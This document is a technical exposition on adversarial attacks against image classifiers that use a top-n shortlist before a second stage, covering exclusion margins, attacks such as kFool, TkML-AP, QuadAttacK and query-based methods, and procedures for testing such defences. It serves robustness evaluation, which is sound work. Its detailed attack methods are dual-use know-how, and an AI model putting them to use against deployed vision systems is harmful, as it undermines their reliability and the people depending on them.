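In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong class the network chose had been among its top five for the unaltered image, and in 59.6% it had been among the top three. If the wrong answers had been random, about 0.4% would have been in the top five. Many of the mistakes were between similar classes, and 84.6% of the examples made from dog photographs were classified as another kind of dog. These results describe the ranking before the attack, so they don't show how often the correct class would have stayed on a shortlist drawn up afterwards.

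Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, looked at both rankings, using photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Their aim was to work out the original answer from the wrong one. They used half of the 36,500 images to learn which original classes usually lead to which wrong answers, and tested the method on the other half. For a ResNet-50 network they report:

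| Attack | Wrong class was second to fifth on the original image | Correct class is in the top five on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.98% |
| DeepFool | 92.10% | 82.59% |
| Gradient attack, any wrong class | 73.87% | 64.06% |
| Gradient attack, random target class | – | 9.30% |
| Gradient attack, least likely class | – | 0.70% |

Only the last column matters for a shortlist of five. DeepFool lowered accuracy in that column by little more than two points, so a designer who tested only with DeepFool would have concluded that the shortlist was safe. A standard attack towards the least likely class left the correct class on the shortlist for fewer than 1% of images, even though the attack was not designed to push the correct class off.

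The DeepFool figures should be read with some caution. The network still ranked the correct class first for 42.54% of the attacked images, compared with 54.25% of the originals. The attack probably failed on some of these images. Others may be images that the network had originally misclassified, since the attacks are designed to change the network's prediction whether or not it was right. Each of the percentages for second to fifth place is also a multiple of 1/38, to within rounding, so the 92.10% may come from a small sample.

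The attacks in both studies, and most of the networks, were already several years old, so the percentages are not estimates for a current selector. The studies do explain why a shortlist could seem safer than it was.

### What a shortlist can add

The shortlist can also prevent errors. If the second stage scores all of ImageNet's classes, an attacker can succeed by promoting any one of 999 wrong classes. Suppose a perturbation makes a diffusion classifier score "teapot" highest for the cicada photograph. If the selector ranks "teapot" 700th, the second stage never scores it and may still output "cicada". An attacker who can't remove "cicada" from the shortlist has to alter the image so that the selector keeps a wrong class and the second stage scores that same class highest.

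The CLIP filter described earlier provides evidence of this benefit on ordinary images. It slightly raised a diffusion classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, so it must have fixed more errors by removing wrong classes than it caused by removing correct ones.

Under attack, let $A_K$ be the robust accuracy of the second stage when it scores all $K$ classes. The effect of the shortlist is then

$$A - A_K = G - L$$

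where $G$, the gain, is the share of images that withstand attack only with the shortlist, and $L$, the loss, is the share that withstand it only without. Every image in $L$ is a victim of exclusion. The full second stage ranks its correct class first under every perturbation, so the shortened version would choose that class too if it were on the list.

The shortlist is worth having for security when $G$ is greater than $L$. It cannot be worth having when $A_K$ is greater than $R_n$, because $A$ cannot exceed $R_n$. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose the true robust accuracy with the shortlist is 54%. If the second stage alone would withstand attack on 70% of the images, the shortlist lowers robust accuracy by 16 points. If the second stage alone would withstand attack on only 45%, the shortlist raises it by nine points, even though exclusion still defeats the shortlist on 400 images.

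A shortlist is most likely to improve accuracy under attack when the selector is hard to attack and the second stage often picks classes that look nothing like the image. The results of Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that the second condition may be less common than one might expect. In 71.1% of their cases the wrong class was already plausible, so a shortlist of the original top five classes would have blocked at most 28.9% of the wrong answers. Diffusion classifiers may make different mistakes from the networks they tested. But an adaptive attacker would also avoid the classes that the selector removes, and a shortlist of five still leaves at least four wrong classes to target.

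Shortlists have an advantage, because pushing the correct class off the list is harder than pushing it out of first place. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* found it easier to defend against attacks that had to push the correct class out of the top five. A defence based on random sampling stopped over 97% of these attacks for each of four attack methods, though an attack adapted to the sampling might succeed more often.

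The selector's top-1 accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how often its shortlist will include the correct class. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) compared models on images altered to hide their content, using 16 broad classes. The best model's worst-case accuracy rose to as much as 87.6% when an image counted as correct if its class was among the first few predictions. But the model with the highest top-1 accuracy did not have the highest top-3 or top-5 accuracy. A designer who picks the selector by top-1 accuracy could therefore choose one that leaves the correct class off the shortlist more often.

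A longer list excludes fewer correct classes but lets in more implausible ones. At $n = K$, the list includes every class, so no accuracy is lost by excluding correct classes or gained by removing wrong ones. The longest practical list is therefore not always the most secure. If the second stage is much more robust than the selector, however, removing wrong classes gains little, and each extra place on the list mainly reduces the loss from excluding correct ones.

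## How an attacker pushes the correct class out of the top n

To push the correct class off a shortlist, an attacker needs to know how close it is to leaving. Sort the selector's scores $g_i(x)$ for all the classes except the correct one, $y$, from highest to lowest, and call the $n$-th of them $g_{(n)}(x)$. The exclusion margin is the difference:

$$m_n(x) = g_y(x) - g_{(n)}(x)$$

While the margin is positive, the correct class stays on the list because fewer than $n$ wrong classes score above it. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative, since at least $n$ wrong classes then score above the correct one. A small change to the image usually changes the margin slightly, so the margin gives the attacker a gradient to follow, which list membership does not.

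For $n = 1$, the attacker can push out the correct class by raising the score of a single wrong class. Suppose four classes have scores 5, 4, 3.5 and 2, and the first is correct. If the attacker raises the second class from 4 to 6, $m_1$ falls from 1 to −1. But $m_2$ is still 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, because only one wrong class has overtaken the correct one. Raising the third class to 6 instead would reduce $m_2$ to 5 − 4 = 1, and raising it further would not reduce $m_2$ any more. To exclude the correct class from a longer list, the attacker has to raise several wrong classes, lower the correct one, or do both.

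The definition also works for a diffusion classifier that keeps a fixed number of classes, if the score is the negative of the average error. For a selector that keeps every class within a threshold $\tau$ of the lowest error, the margin is instead $\tau - (e_y - e_m)$, where $e_y$ is the correct class's error and $e_m$ is the lowest error. The selector drops the correct class when this margin reaches zero.

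### A linear example

A simple selector lets us calculate exactly how much harder it is to exclude a class from a longer list. Suppose each score is $g_i(x) = w_i \cdot x$, where the weight vectors $w_i$ are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others). The scores are again 5, 4, 3.5 and 2, and the first class is correct.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes score $i$ by $d_i = w_i \cdot \delta$. Because the weights are perpendicular, the attacker can choose each $d_i$ freely, and the shortest perturbation that produces a given set of changes has an L2 length of $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$. The attacker then needs to find the changes that bring the margin to zero with the shortest perturbation.

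For $n = 1$, the attacker has to make the first two scores equal. They are 1 apart, and the smallest change that does this lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. Its length is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$.

For $n = 2$, the second and third classes both have to draw level with the first, at some score $t$. The attacker minimises

$$(5 - t)^2 + (t - 4)^2 + (t - 3.5)^2$$

and the best $t$ is the average of the three scores, about 4.17. The changes are then −0.83, +0.17 and +0.67, with a length of about 1.08.

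For $n = 3$, the attacker leaves the second class at 4, since a wrong class may stay above the correct one, and averages the other three scores to get $t = 3.5$. The correct class falls by 1.5, the fourth class rises by 1.5, and the third is already at 3.5, so the length is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.12$. Averaging all four scores would give 3.625 and needlessly lower the second class.

| List length | Margin before the attack | Scores at the edge of exclusion | L2 length of the change |
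|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.17, 4.17, 4.17, 2 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5, 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 2.12 |

With orthonormal weights, the smallest perturbation that pushes the correct class out of the top $n$ has a size between $m_n/\sqrt{2}$ and $m_n$. A perturbation of size $m_n$ is enough because it can lower the correct class's score by $m_n$ without changing any other score. A perturbation smaller than $m_n/\sqrt{2}$ can't work because at least one class that started $n$-th or lower among the wrong classes has to catch up with the correct one, and closing a gap between two scores takes a perturbation of at least the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

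A longer list therefore protects the correct class only if the extra places go to classes that score well below it. If the fourth class had scored 3.4 instead of 2, an attacker would have needed a change of 1.27 to push the correct class out of the top three, not much more than to push it out of the top two.

In any classifier, including a deep network, a change that excludes a class from the top $n + 1$ also excludes it from the top $n$, so the smallest change needed never shrinks as $n$ grows. The tripling from 0.71 to 2.12 doesn't generalise to deep networks, because there the gradients of the scores have different lengths, are not perpendicular, and change as the image changes. If the same change to a photograph makes "cicada" less likely and "fly", "dragonfly" and "lacewing" all more likely, moving all three above "cicada" takes a change only slightly larger than moving one above it.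 If raising "fly" lowers "dragonfly", exclusion takes a larger change than the example suggests. The margin alone doesn't determine how large a change is needed, because it doesn't measure how quickly the scores respond to changes in the pixels.

### The choice of loss function

The loss function that a white-box attack follows determines which scores change. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. In the linear example, following it lowers the first score and raises the second, which is ideal for $n = 1$. It is inefficient for $n = 2$ because the third score never rises, so the correct class has to fall to 3.5. The second class rises needlessly to 5.5, and the change has a length of 2.12, almost twice the minimum.

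An attacker avoids this by reducing the exclusion margin itself. With $n = 2$, the first steps lower the correct class and raise the third class until it reaches 4. After that, the second and third classes alternate as the $n$-th competitor and rise together. With small steps, the attack ends at the minimum of 1.08.

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that the usual losses favour speed over strength, propose a loss that does not depend on $n$ at all. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a class. Their normalised version takes the cross-entropy for the correct class and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves

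$$L(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x) - z_y(x)$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$. The attacker maximises $L$, so each step tries to lower the correct class and raise all the others by the same small amount. Ordinary cross-entropy raises each wrong class in proportion to its probability, so most of the effort goes to the few classes that are already close.

| What the attacker follows in the linear example | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
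|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 0.71 | 2.12 | 4.24 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 0.87 | 1.30 | 2.60 |
| Exclusion margin, in small steps | 0.71 | 1.08 | 2.12 |

Normalised cross-entropy is never the most efficient choice here, but it requires only 20% to 22% more than the minimum at every length, and the attacker doesn't have to know the length.

The difference between losses is just as clear on a real network. Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 using 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and 20 steps. Cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss and the normalised loss all succeeded on every image by the usual top-1 measure. After the attack, the average rank of the correct class was 391 with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with the normalised loss. With the normalised loss, the correct class ranked last of the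 1,000 classes for every image, so any shorter list would have excluded it.

The experiment measured how far a fixed budget, twice the common 8/255, can push the correct class down the ranking. It does not show how small a budget would remove the class from the top five or ten. The new loss also makes slower progress in the first few steps, so it may be a poor choice for an attacker who can take only a handful.

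A small change to an existing attack gets most of the benefit. The attacker divides the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy, which spreads the gradient over more classes. A temperature of 2 moved the correct class's average rank from 753 to 947, and a temperature of 8 moved it to 999.6.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the altered images on networks that the attacker had not used to make them. On a DenseNet-121, the normalised loss changed the top class about as often as ordinary cross-entropy (75.8% and 75.4% of images), but the average rank of the correct class was 72 with the normalised loss and 34 with cross-entropy. With three standard techniques for making attacks transfer better, the averages rose to 483 and 221. An attacker can therefore do some damage to a selector whose weights are secret. The amount of damage is harder to judge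 from an average, because a few images where the correct class falls very far down the ranking can raise it a lot, and in the first test about a quarter of the attacks left the correct class in first place.

### kFool

kFool, the method of Tursynbek and colleagues, aims at $n$ classes from the start. It extends DeepFool, which treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the image and estimates the distance to each decision boundary, the surface where a wrong class draws level with the correct one:

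$$r_i = \frac{g_y(x) - g_i(x)}{\|\nabla g_y(x) - \nabla g_i(x)\|_2}$$

DeepFool then moves towards the nearest boundary, which can take the image further from the others. kFool takes the $n$ wrong classes with the highest scores and moves in the direction that shortens the sum of their distances fastest:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\nabla g_i(x) - \nabla g_y(x)}{\|\nabla g_i(x) - \nabla g_y(x)\|_2}$$

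The attack recalculates the gradients and repeats the step until the correct class has left the top $n$. In the linear example with $n = 2$, a perturbation in this direction needs a length of 1.22 to exclude the correct class, about 13% more than the minimum, because it raises the second class as fast as the third even though the second is already closer to the correct class.

On undefended networks, kFool almost always succeeds. With $n = 3$ on CIFAR-10, it pushed the original class out of the top three for 99.4% of images, and the L2 norm of the change was on average 1.7% of the image's. With $n = 5$ and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the figures were 99.8% and 0.43%. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to this task succeeded equally often with changes about half as large, but it took more than 30 seconds per image, while kFool took less than one. kFool therefore gives a quick upper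 estimate of the smallest change needed, and an attacker willing to spend more time can find a smaller one.

In the same comparison, Tursynbek and colleagues also adapted projected gradient descent to exclude a class from the top three. On CIFAR-10, this attack worked for only half of the images, although its changes were nearly six times as large as kFool's. Anyone who had used only this attack would have wrongly concluded that the other half were safe, even though the network was equally fragile under both attacks.

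Another test used versions of DeepFool and kFool designed for the L-infinity norm. DeepFool only had to push the correct class out of first place, while kFool had to push it out of the top three on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and out of the top five on ImageNet. kFool's changes were between 2 and 2.8 times as large as DeepFool's, depending on the dataset and on the norm used to measure them. This increase would hardly stop an attacker, since on ImageNet the L2 length of kFool's change was still only 0.61% of the image's.

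Tursynbek and colleagues also ran kFool with $n = 5$ on ImageNet classifiers defended by training on adversarial examples, with budgets of various sizes during training. kFool needed larger changes to push the correct class out of the top five than it did on undefended networks. This is encouraging for designers, because the training used only attacks on first place but apparently helped with the lower ranks too. However, kFool may not find the smallest change that works, so the test does not establish a budget within which the correct class stays in the top five.

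### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can use one perturbation on many images instead of computing a new one for each. Tursynbek and colleagues used kFool to build such a universal perturbation, which pushes the original class out of the top $n$ for most images. Their algorithm goes through a collection of images and adds the current perturbation to each one. If the original class is still in the top $n$, kFool computes an extra change, and the algorithm adds this to the perturbation and trims the result to fit the size limit.

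They built patterns with $n = 3$ from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, and tested them on 40,000 others. The rates below are the shares of test images for which the class that the network originally ranked first left the top three:

| Network, without a defence | Ordinary universal perturbation | Universal perturbation aimed at the top three |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
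| VGG-16 | 68.8% | 73.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.3% | 85.5% |

The ordinary version, which aims only to change the top prediction, does nearly as well. A universal pattern has to work on many different images, so it probably pushes the original class further down the ranking than a minimal change fitted to a single image would.

The patterns were much less effective on other networks. The one made for VGG-16 pushed the original class out of MobileNetV2's top three for 42% of images, while the one made for MobileNetV2 did so on VGG-16 for only 15%. Keeping the selector secret would help against this attack, though not reliably.

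### A loss for images with several labels

Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, attack systems that attach several labels to one photograph, such as "person", "dog" and "car". Their attacker looks for a small perturbation that pushes all the correct labels out of the top $n$:

$$\min_\delta \; \frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \Big[\max_{j \in Y} g_j(x + \delta) - g_{[n+1]}(x + \delta)\Big]_+$$

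Here $Y$ is the set of correct labels, $g_{[n+1]}$ is the $(n+1)$-th highest of all the scores, and $[a]_+$ is $a$ when $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change small. If there is only one correct label and it is still on the list, the term in brackets is the exclusion margin. Once the label is off the list, the term is zero and the attacker gains nothing by pushing it further down.

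This term involves only two labels at a time. Hu and colleagues replace it with the average gap between the highest-scoring correct label and the labels ranked below the first $n$. This average is smoother than the original term and never smaller than it. Each step can then raise the scores of many low-ranked labels at once.

They tested the attack on undefended networks, using 1,000 images each from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 possible labels, and MS COCO, which has 80. The PASCAL VOC network was an Inception-v3, and the MS COCO network was based on ResNet-50. The size of the change is its L2 length divided by the number of pixels, given in hundredths, so it can't be compared with the figures for other methods.

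| n | Success, PASCAL VOC | Size | Success, MS COCO | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.51 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.59 |

Expanding the list from three labels to ten made the attacker's changes only 20% to 24% larger. On PASCAL VOC, a list of ten gave almost no protection, even though it contains half of all the labels.

Under Hu and colleagues' formula for success, an attack on an image with several correct labels can succeed while some of those labels are still in the top n. MS COCO images have 3.67 correct labels on average, so the 100% success rate may overstate how often the attack removed them all. The PASCAL VOC results are a better guide to how often that happens, because those images average 1.43 correct labels.

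They also adapted kFool to several labels, and it did much worse. With $n = 10$ on MS COCO, it succeeded for 68.1% of images, with changes 28 times as large. kFool was designed for images with one correct class, where it succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the worse results reflect the adaptation more than kFool itself.

The attacker needs some idea of how long the list is. When Hu and colleagues ran their attack with $n = 3$ on PASCAL VOC, it succeeded for 3.6% of images against a list of five and 0.3% against a list of ten. As with kFool on CIFAR-10, the correct labels tended to land just below the ranks the attack was built to clear. A designer can't rely on keeping the list length secret, though, because an attack that clears the top ten also clears every shorter list, and in these tests it took less than a quarter more effort.

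### Attacks that fix the whole list

Some attackers choose the entire list. In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker picks $K$ wrong classes and a ranking for them, and the network has to put exactly those classes in the first $K$ places in exactly that order. (In this literature, $K$ is the length of the attacker's list, not the number of all classes.)

Zhang and Wu introduced ordered top-k attacks in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019), partly because ordinary attacks leave the correct class close to the top. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an undefended ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. With a long search for the smallest change, the attack succeeded on every image, but the correct class stayed in the top five for 87% of them and its average rank was 2.6. A shorter search produced larger changes and left the correct class in the top five for only 50.5%.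 Improving an attack that targets only the top prediction can therefore make a top-n defence look safer.

In the paper's own method, adversarial distillation, the attacker first chooses the probabilities the network should output. The first target gets a raw score of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on, and all other classes get scores near zero or scores based on how similar their names are to the targets. The attacker then searches for a small change that brings the network's output close to these probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

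With a long search, the method succeeded on all 1,000 test images. These are the average L2 lengths for the ResNet-50, with every value in the image between 0 and 1:

| Target | L2 length of the change |
|---|---|
| One random wrong class in first place | 0.47 |
| Five random wrong classes, in order | 1.35 |
| The five wrong classes that scored highest on the original image, in order | 0.65 |
| The five that scored lowest, in order | 1.47 |

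All of the last three rows exclude the correct class from the top five, so an attacker who only wants exclusion never needs a larger change than the smallest of them. A length of 0.65 is tiny. An ImageNet photograph at this resolution has 150,528 values, and the same length spread evenly would move each of them by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. (The actual changes are less even, and the largest is typically about six steps.)

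Forcing a specific ordered list of top classes is much harder than excluding the correct class. With 1,000 classes, there are about $10^{15}$ possible ordered top-five lists without the correct class. Any of these lists achieves exclusion, but only one satisfies the ordered attack. In the linear example, excluding the first class from the top two requires a perturbation of at least 1.08. Putting the fourth class first and the third class second raises this minimum to 2.17.

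*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) extends the attack to longer lists. The last layer of a typical image classifier is linear, so its scores are weighted sums of a few hundred or a few thousand features that the earlier layers compute. The required order is therefore a set of linear conditions on the features: the first target must score higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the last target higher than every class that is not on the list. At each step, the method finds the nearest set of features that meets all the conditions by solving a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem for which fast exact solvers exist. It then changes the image slightly to move its features towards that solution, and repeats.

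With a single run of 60 steps on an undefended DenseNet-121, this put ten random classes in the prescribed order for 99.6% of images and fifteen for 98.5%, with average L2 lengths of 4.63 and 6.18. ViT-B, a transformer network without a defence, held out better:

| Length of the prescribed list | Success on ViT-B | L2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.8% | 5.08 |
| 15 | 70.6% | 6.28 |
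| 20 | 59.6% | 8.65 |

The attack counted as a failure if any of the twenty classes was out of order, so the correct class may have been far down the ranking even when the attack failed. The last row therefore shows that the correct class was excluded when the attack succeeded, but not that a list of twenty keeps it for the other 40% of images.

The sizes also depend heavily on how hard the attacker searches. For ten classes on a ResNet-50, the average length was 5.06 after one run of 60 steps. When Paniagua and colleagues tried nine settings for the balance between success and size, with 60 steps each, the average fell to 1.94 and the success rate stayed above 99.8%. Part of the increase in size for longer lists in these figures is therefore due to short searches.

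### An attack that needs only queries

All the methods so far use the gradients of a network, either the selector itself or a stand-in for it. *GSBA$^K$* does not use these gradients. Its attacker sends images to the classifier and receives the probabilities of all the classes, which make the exclusion margin easy to compute.

The attack then works in three stages:

1. The attacker adds many small patterns of random noise to the image and records how each one changes the margin. Averaging the patterns, with those that lower the margin most counting most, gives an estimate of the gradient. The attacker moves the image in that direction and repeats this until the correct class leaves the top $n$.
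2. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point right at the edge of exclusion.
3. From there, the attacker estimates the gradient again and searches along a semicircle for another point on the edge that is closer to the original image. This stage repeats until the queries run out.

The noise consists of smooth, low-frequency patterns, because these contain much of the useful gradient information and there are fewer of them to explore.

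The authors tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that an undefended ResNet-50 had classified correctly. With an L2 budget of 2, it excluded the correct class for these shares of the images:

| Queries per image | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 25.6% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| 5,000 | 85.3% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 83.7% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
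| 30,000 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 93.9% | 92.6% |

A longer list helps a lot against an attacker with 1,000 queries and very little against one with 30,000. It also helps less when the attacker's budget is larger. With 30,000 queries and a budget of 1, success fell from 87.9% for $n = 1$ to 61.3% for $n = 4$, but with a budget of 4 it fell only from 100% to 99.4%. The tests stop at $n = 4$, so they don't measure how well the attack would work against a list of 20.

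For comparison, the Square attack, an older query method, was tested with a loss based on the same margin. It did worse than the new method in most tests but better in some with few queries. With 1,000 queries and a budget of 4, it excluded the correct class from the top four for 41.3% of images, compared with 34.2% for the new method.

If a deployed defence returns only its final answer, the attacker can't see the selector's probabilities, so they can't run this attack on it directly. But if the selector is a public model, like the CLIP network in the diffusion classifier of Li and colleagues, the attacker can download it and query their copy as often as they like. With the weights, they can also use the faster gradient methods.

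## How to test a defence that uses a shortlist

An exclusion attack tests only the selector. To learn how well the whole defence holds up, a tester also has to attack the second stage and combine the results image by image:

1. Mark every point where the defence drops classes, and make the code record whether the correct class is still on the list after each one.
2. Run an exclusion attack on the selector. If there are several cuts, attack each of them.
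3. Attack the second stage while keeping the correct class on the list.
4. Attack both stages together.
5. Give every altered image to the complete defence, and count an original image as safe only if it survives all the attacks.
6. Repeat everything for several list lengths and several budgets.

In step 3, the attack succeeds when a wrong class on the list outscores the correct one in the second stage. An attack that doesn't account for the selector may waste its budget promoting "teapot", which the second stage never scores. It is simpler to pick one wrong class from the list, attack towards it, and try the next one if that fails. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that attacks aimed at a chosen class are sometimes easier to formulate than attacks aimed at any wrong class.

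Step 4 is needed because the attacks in steps 2 and 3 are imperfect. When the defence answers wrongly, the correct class is either missing from the shortlist or on it but not chosen. Perfect attacks would find both kinds of failure, but real attacks miss some. An attack that must keep the correct class on the shortlist also can't pass through images where that class is briefly missing.

The loss for the joint attack depends on two margins. One is the exclusion margin $m_n$. The other, $s$, is the correct class's second-stage score minus the highest score of any other class on the list. The smaller of the two is a better loss than their sum, the more obvious choice, because it is negative exactly when the answer is wrong. The tester may have to rescale one margin, since the two stages use different units. The sum can be lower for a right answer than for a wrong one. If both margins are 0.1,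 the sum is 0.2 and the answer is still right. If $m_n$ is −0.1 and $s$ is 5, the answer is wrong but the sum is 4.9, so minimising the sum favours the first case. *On Adaptive Attacks* found that many evaluations had used losses with this kind of fault, so that even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find an attack.

The tester can check the runs in step 6 against each other. Exclusion should succeed at least as often when the list is shorter or the budget is larger, because a change that works with a longer list or a smaller budget still works. If exclusion succeeds less often in the easier setting, the tester can reuse the successful images from the harder one. A run with $n = K$ gives the second stage's accuracy without a shortlist, which the tester needs to judge whether the shortlist helps.

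### An example with 200 images

Suppose a defence classifies 200 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. It misclassifies 70 of them under the exclusion attack and 60 under the attack on the second stage, with 25 images in both groups.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Broken only by exclusion | 45 |
| Broken only by the second-stage attack | 35 |
| Broken by both | 25 |
| Safe from both | 95 |

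Reported separately, the attacks leave 65% and 70% accuracy. Together they leave 95 of the 200 images, or 47.5%.

Readers need the combined accuracy, and they can't work it out from a paper that reports only the two separate totals. With the same 70 and 60 broken images, the combined accuracy could be as low as 35%, if no image was broken by both attacks, or as high as 65%, if exclusion also broke all 60.

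The joint attack may lower the figure further. If it breaks nine of the remaining 95 images, accuracy drops to 43%. Images that the defence gets wrong without an attack also count as errors. If the 200 images came from a test set of 250, the 86 images still classified correctly would give a robust accuracy of 34.4%.

The table also helps in choosing a repair. Stopping exclusion completely would save only 45 images, because the second-stage attack would still succeed on the other 25.

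### Why the cut blocks gradients

Without these steps, running projected gradient descent on the complete defence will usually fail to change the selector's list. Suppose the list has three places, and the selector gives the third-ranked class, "cicada", a score of 0.19 and the fourth-ranked class 0.18. Lowering the score for "cicada" by 0.02 would remove it from the list, but lowering it by 0.001 or 0.005 leaves the same three classes there, so the final loss doesn't change. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero except where two classes tie for the last place on the list, where it doesn't exist. The gradient therefore contains information only about the second stage, and the attack can't use it to find the slightly larger change that would remove "cicada".

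The easiest workaround is to leave the shortlist out of the calculation and optimise the exclusion margin, or another loss on the selector's scores.

For the joint attack, a smooth substitute for the list can help. One possibility is to keep every class but add a penalty to its second-stage score:

$$\tilde h_i(x) = h_i(x) + \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{g_i(x) - b(x)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

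Here $b(x)$ is halfway between the $n$-th and $(n+1)$-th highest selector scores. A class scoring far above $b$ gets almost no penalty, while a class scoring far below it gets a penalty so large that it can hardly win. The constant $T$ sets how sharp the cutoff is. A small $T$ approximates the real shortlist more closely but weakens the gradient again. For a class whose selector score is 1 above $b$, the slope of the penalty is 0.27 when $T = 1$ and only 0.00045 when $T = 0.1$.

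The tester should use the substitute only to compute the gradient and use the real shortlist for everything else. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute throughout, the attack failed completely on one defence and was far less effective on another. They also warn that attacks with approximate gradients often need more steps.

A defence called k-Winners-Take-All contains a similar obstacle. It keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which is the same operation applied to internal signals instead of classes. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial examples, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *On Adaptive Attacks* reports that the loss stayed roughly constant over tiny regions and then jumped, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss nearby. The paper's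 attack therefore averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image for each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Averaging on this scale would be impractical for a diffusion classifier because it needs two million gradients per image. If each gradient required 500 model evaluations (50 for each of ten classes) at the speed of Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, attacking one image would take nearly four months. Attacking the selector's scores directly avoids most of this computation when the selector is a separate, fast model.

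### Signs of a faulty test

If a defence can neither refuse to answer nor fall back on all $K$ classes, its final accuracy can't exceed the selector's top-$n$ accuracy on the same altered images. A higher final accuracy points to a bug, such as code that builds the shortlist from the original image, or to figures taken from different attacks. For example, if top-$n$ accuracy is 65% after an exclusion attack and final accuracy is 80% after an ordinary attack, there may be no bug, but the 80% overstates robustness because the defence can be at most 65% accurate on the images from the exclusion attack.

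Accuracy that stays above zero under an unlimited budget is another sign that the attack is failing for some reason other than the strength of the defence. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey. A deterministic selector would then return the same list for every image. With 1,000 equally common classes and a list of ten, the correct class could be on that list for at most 1% of the images. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so accuracy should be zero.

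A tester should keep adding attack steps and restarts from new random points until the accuracy stops falling. The original test of k-Winners-Take-All used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and *On Adaptive Attacks* notes that restarts alone can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more.

Athalye and colleagues list several other signs that gradients are misleading the attack:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
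- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

Random search can also succeed because a defence's scores vary widely from run to run. One defence in *On Adaptive Attacks* estimates a score for each class from ten random samples. A few thousand random changes per image pushed its accuracy on MNIST below 50%, mainly because of this variation. The same could happen to a diffusion classifier that drops hundreds of classes after two evaluations each. For such a defence, the tester should rerun every successful adversarial image with fresh noise and report how often it still fools the defence. The attack should average the gradient over several noise draws.

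### What re-evaluations have found

Published defences often fail when they are carefully retested. *On Adaptive Attacks*, from 2020, examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all had come with tests that their designers considered adaptive. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, so a tester can't rely on a ready-made tool.

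In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested nine defences that adjust the image or the network during classification. All nine were less accurate than originally reported. One defence's accuracy dropped from 51.02% to 3.7%, even though it took 518 times as long to run as the network it was meant to protect. Four others, including Hedge Defense by Wu and colleagues, made an already robust network slightly weaker. These results are several years old and none of the nine defences uses a shortlist, but two details of the work apply directly to testing one that does.

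The first problem arises when testers transfer images from one model to another. One defence was originally tested on images made by attacking its underlying network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one, so most of the images in this test were unaltered. It also stops strengthening an attack once the network misclassifies the image. In the retest on 1,000 images, this procedure gave the defence 60.9% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues attacked every image and kept raising the loss after misclassification, accuracy was 52.2%, below the underlying network's 53.9%. The same problem arises when testers run an exclusion attack on a selector and feed the output to the complete defence.

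They also reported the accuracy of the underlying network next to that of each defence. Only this comparison showed that four of the defences lowered accuracy. For a defence that uses a shortlist, the equivalent baseline is the second stage's accuracy when it chooses among all $K$ classes.

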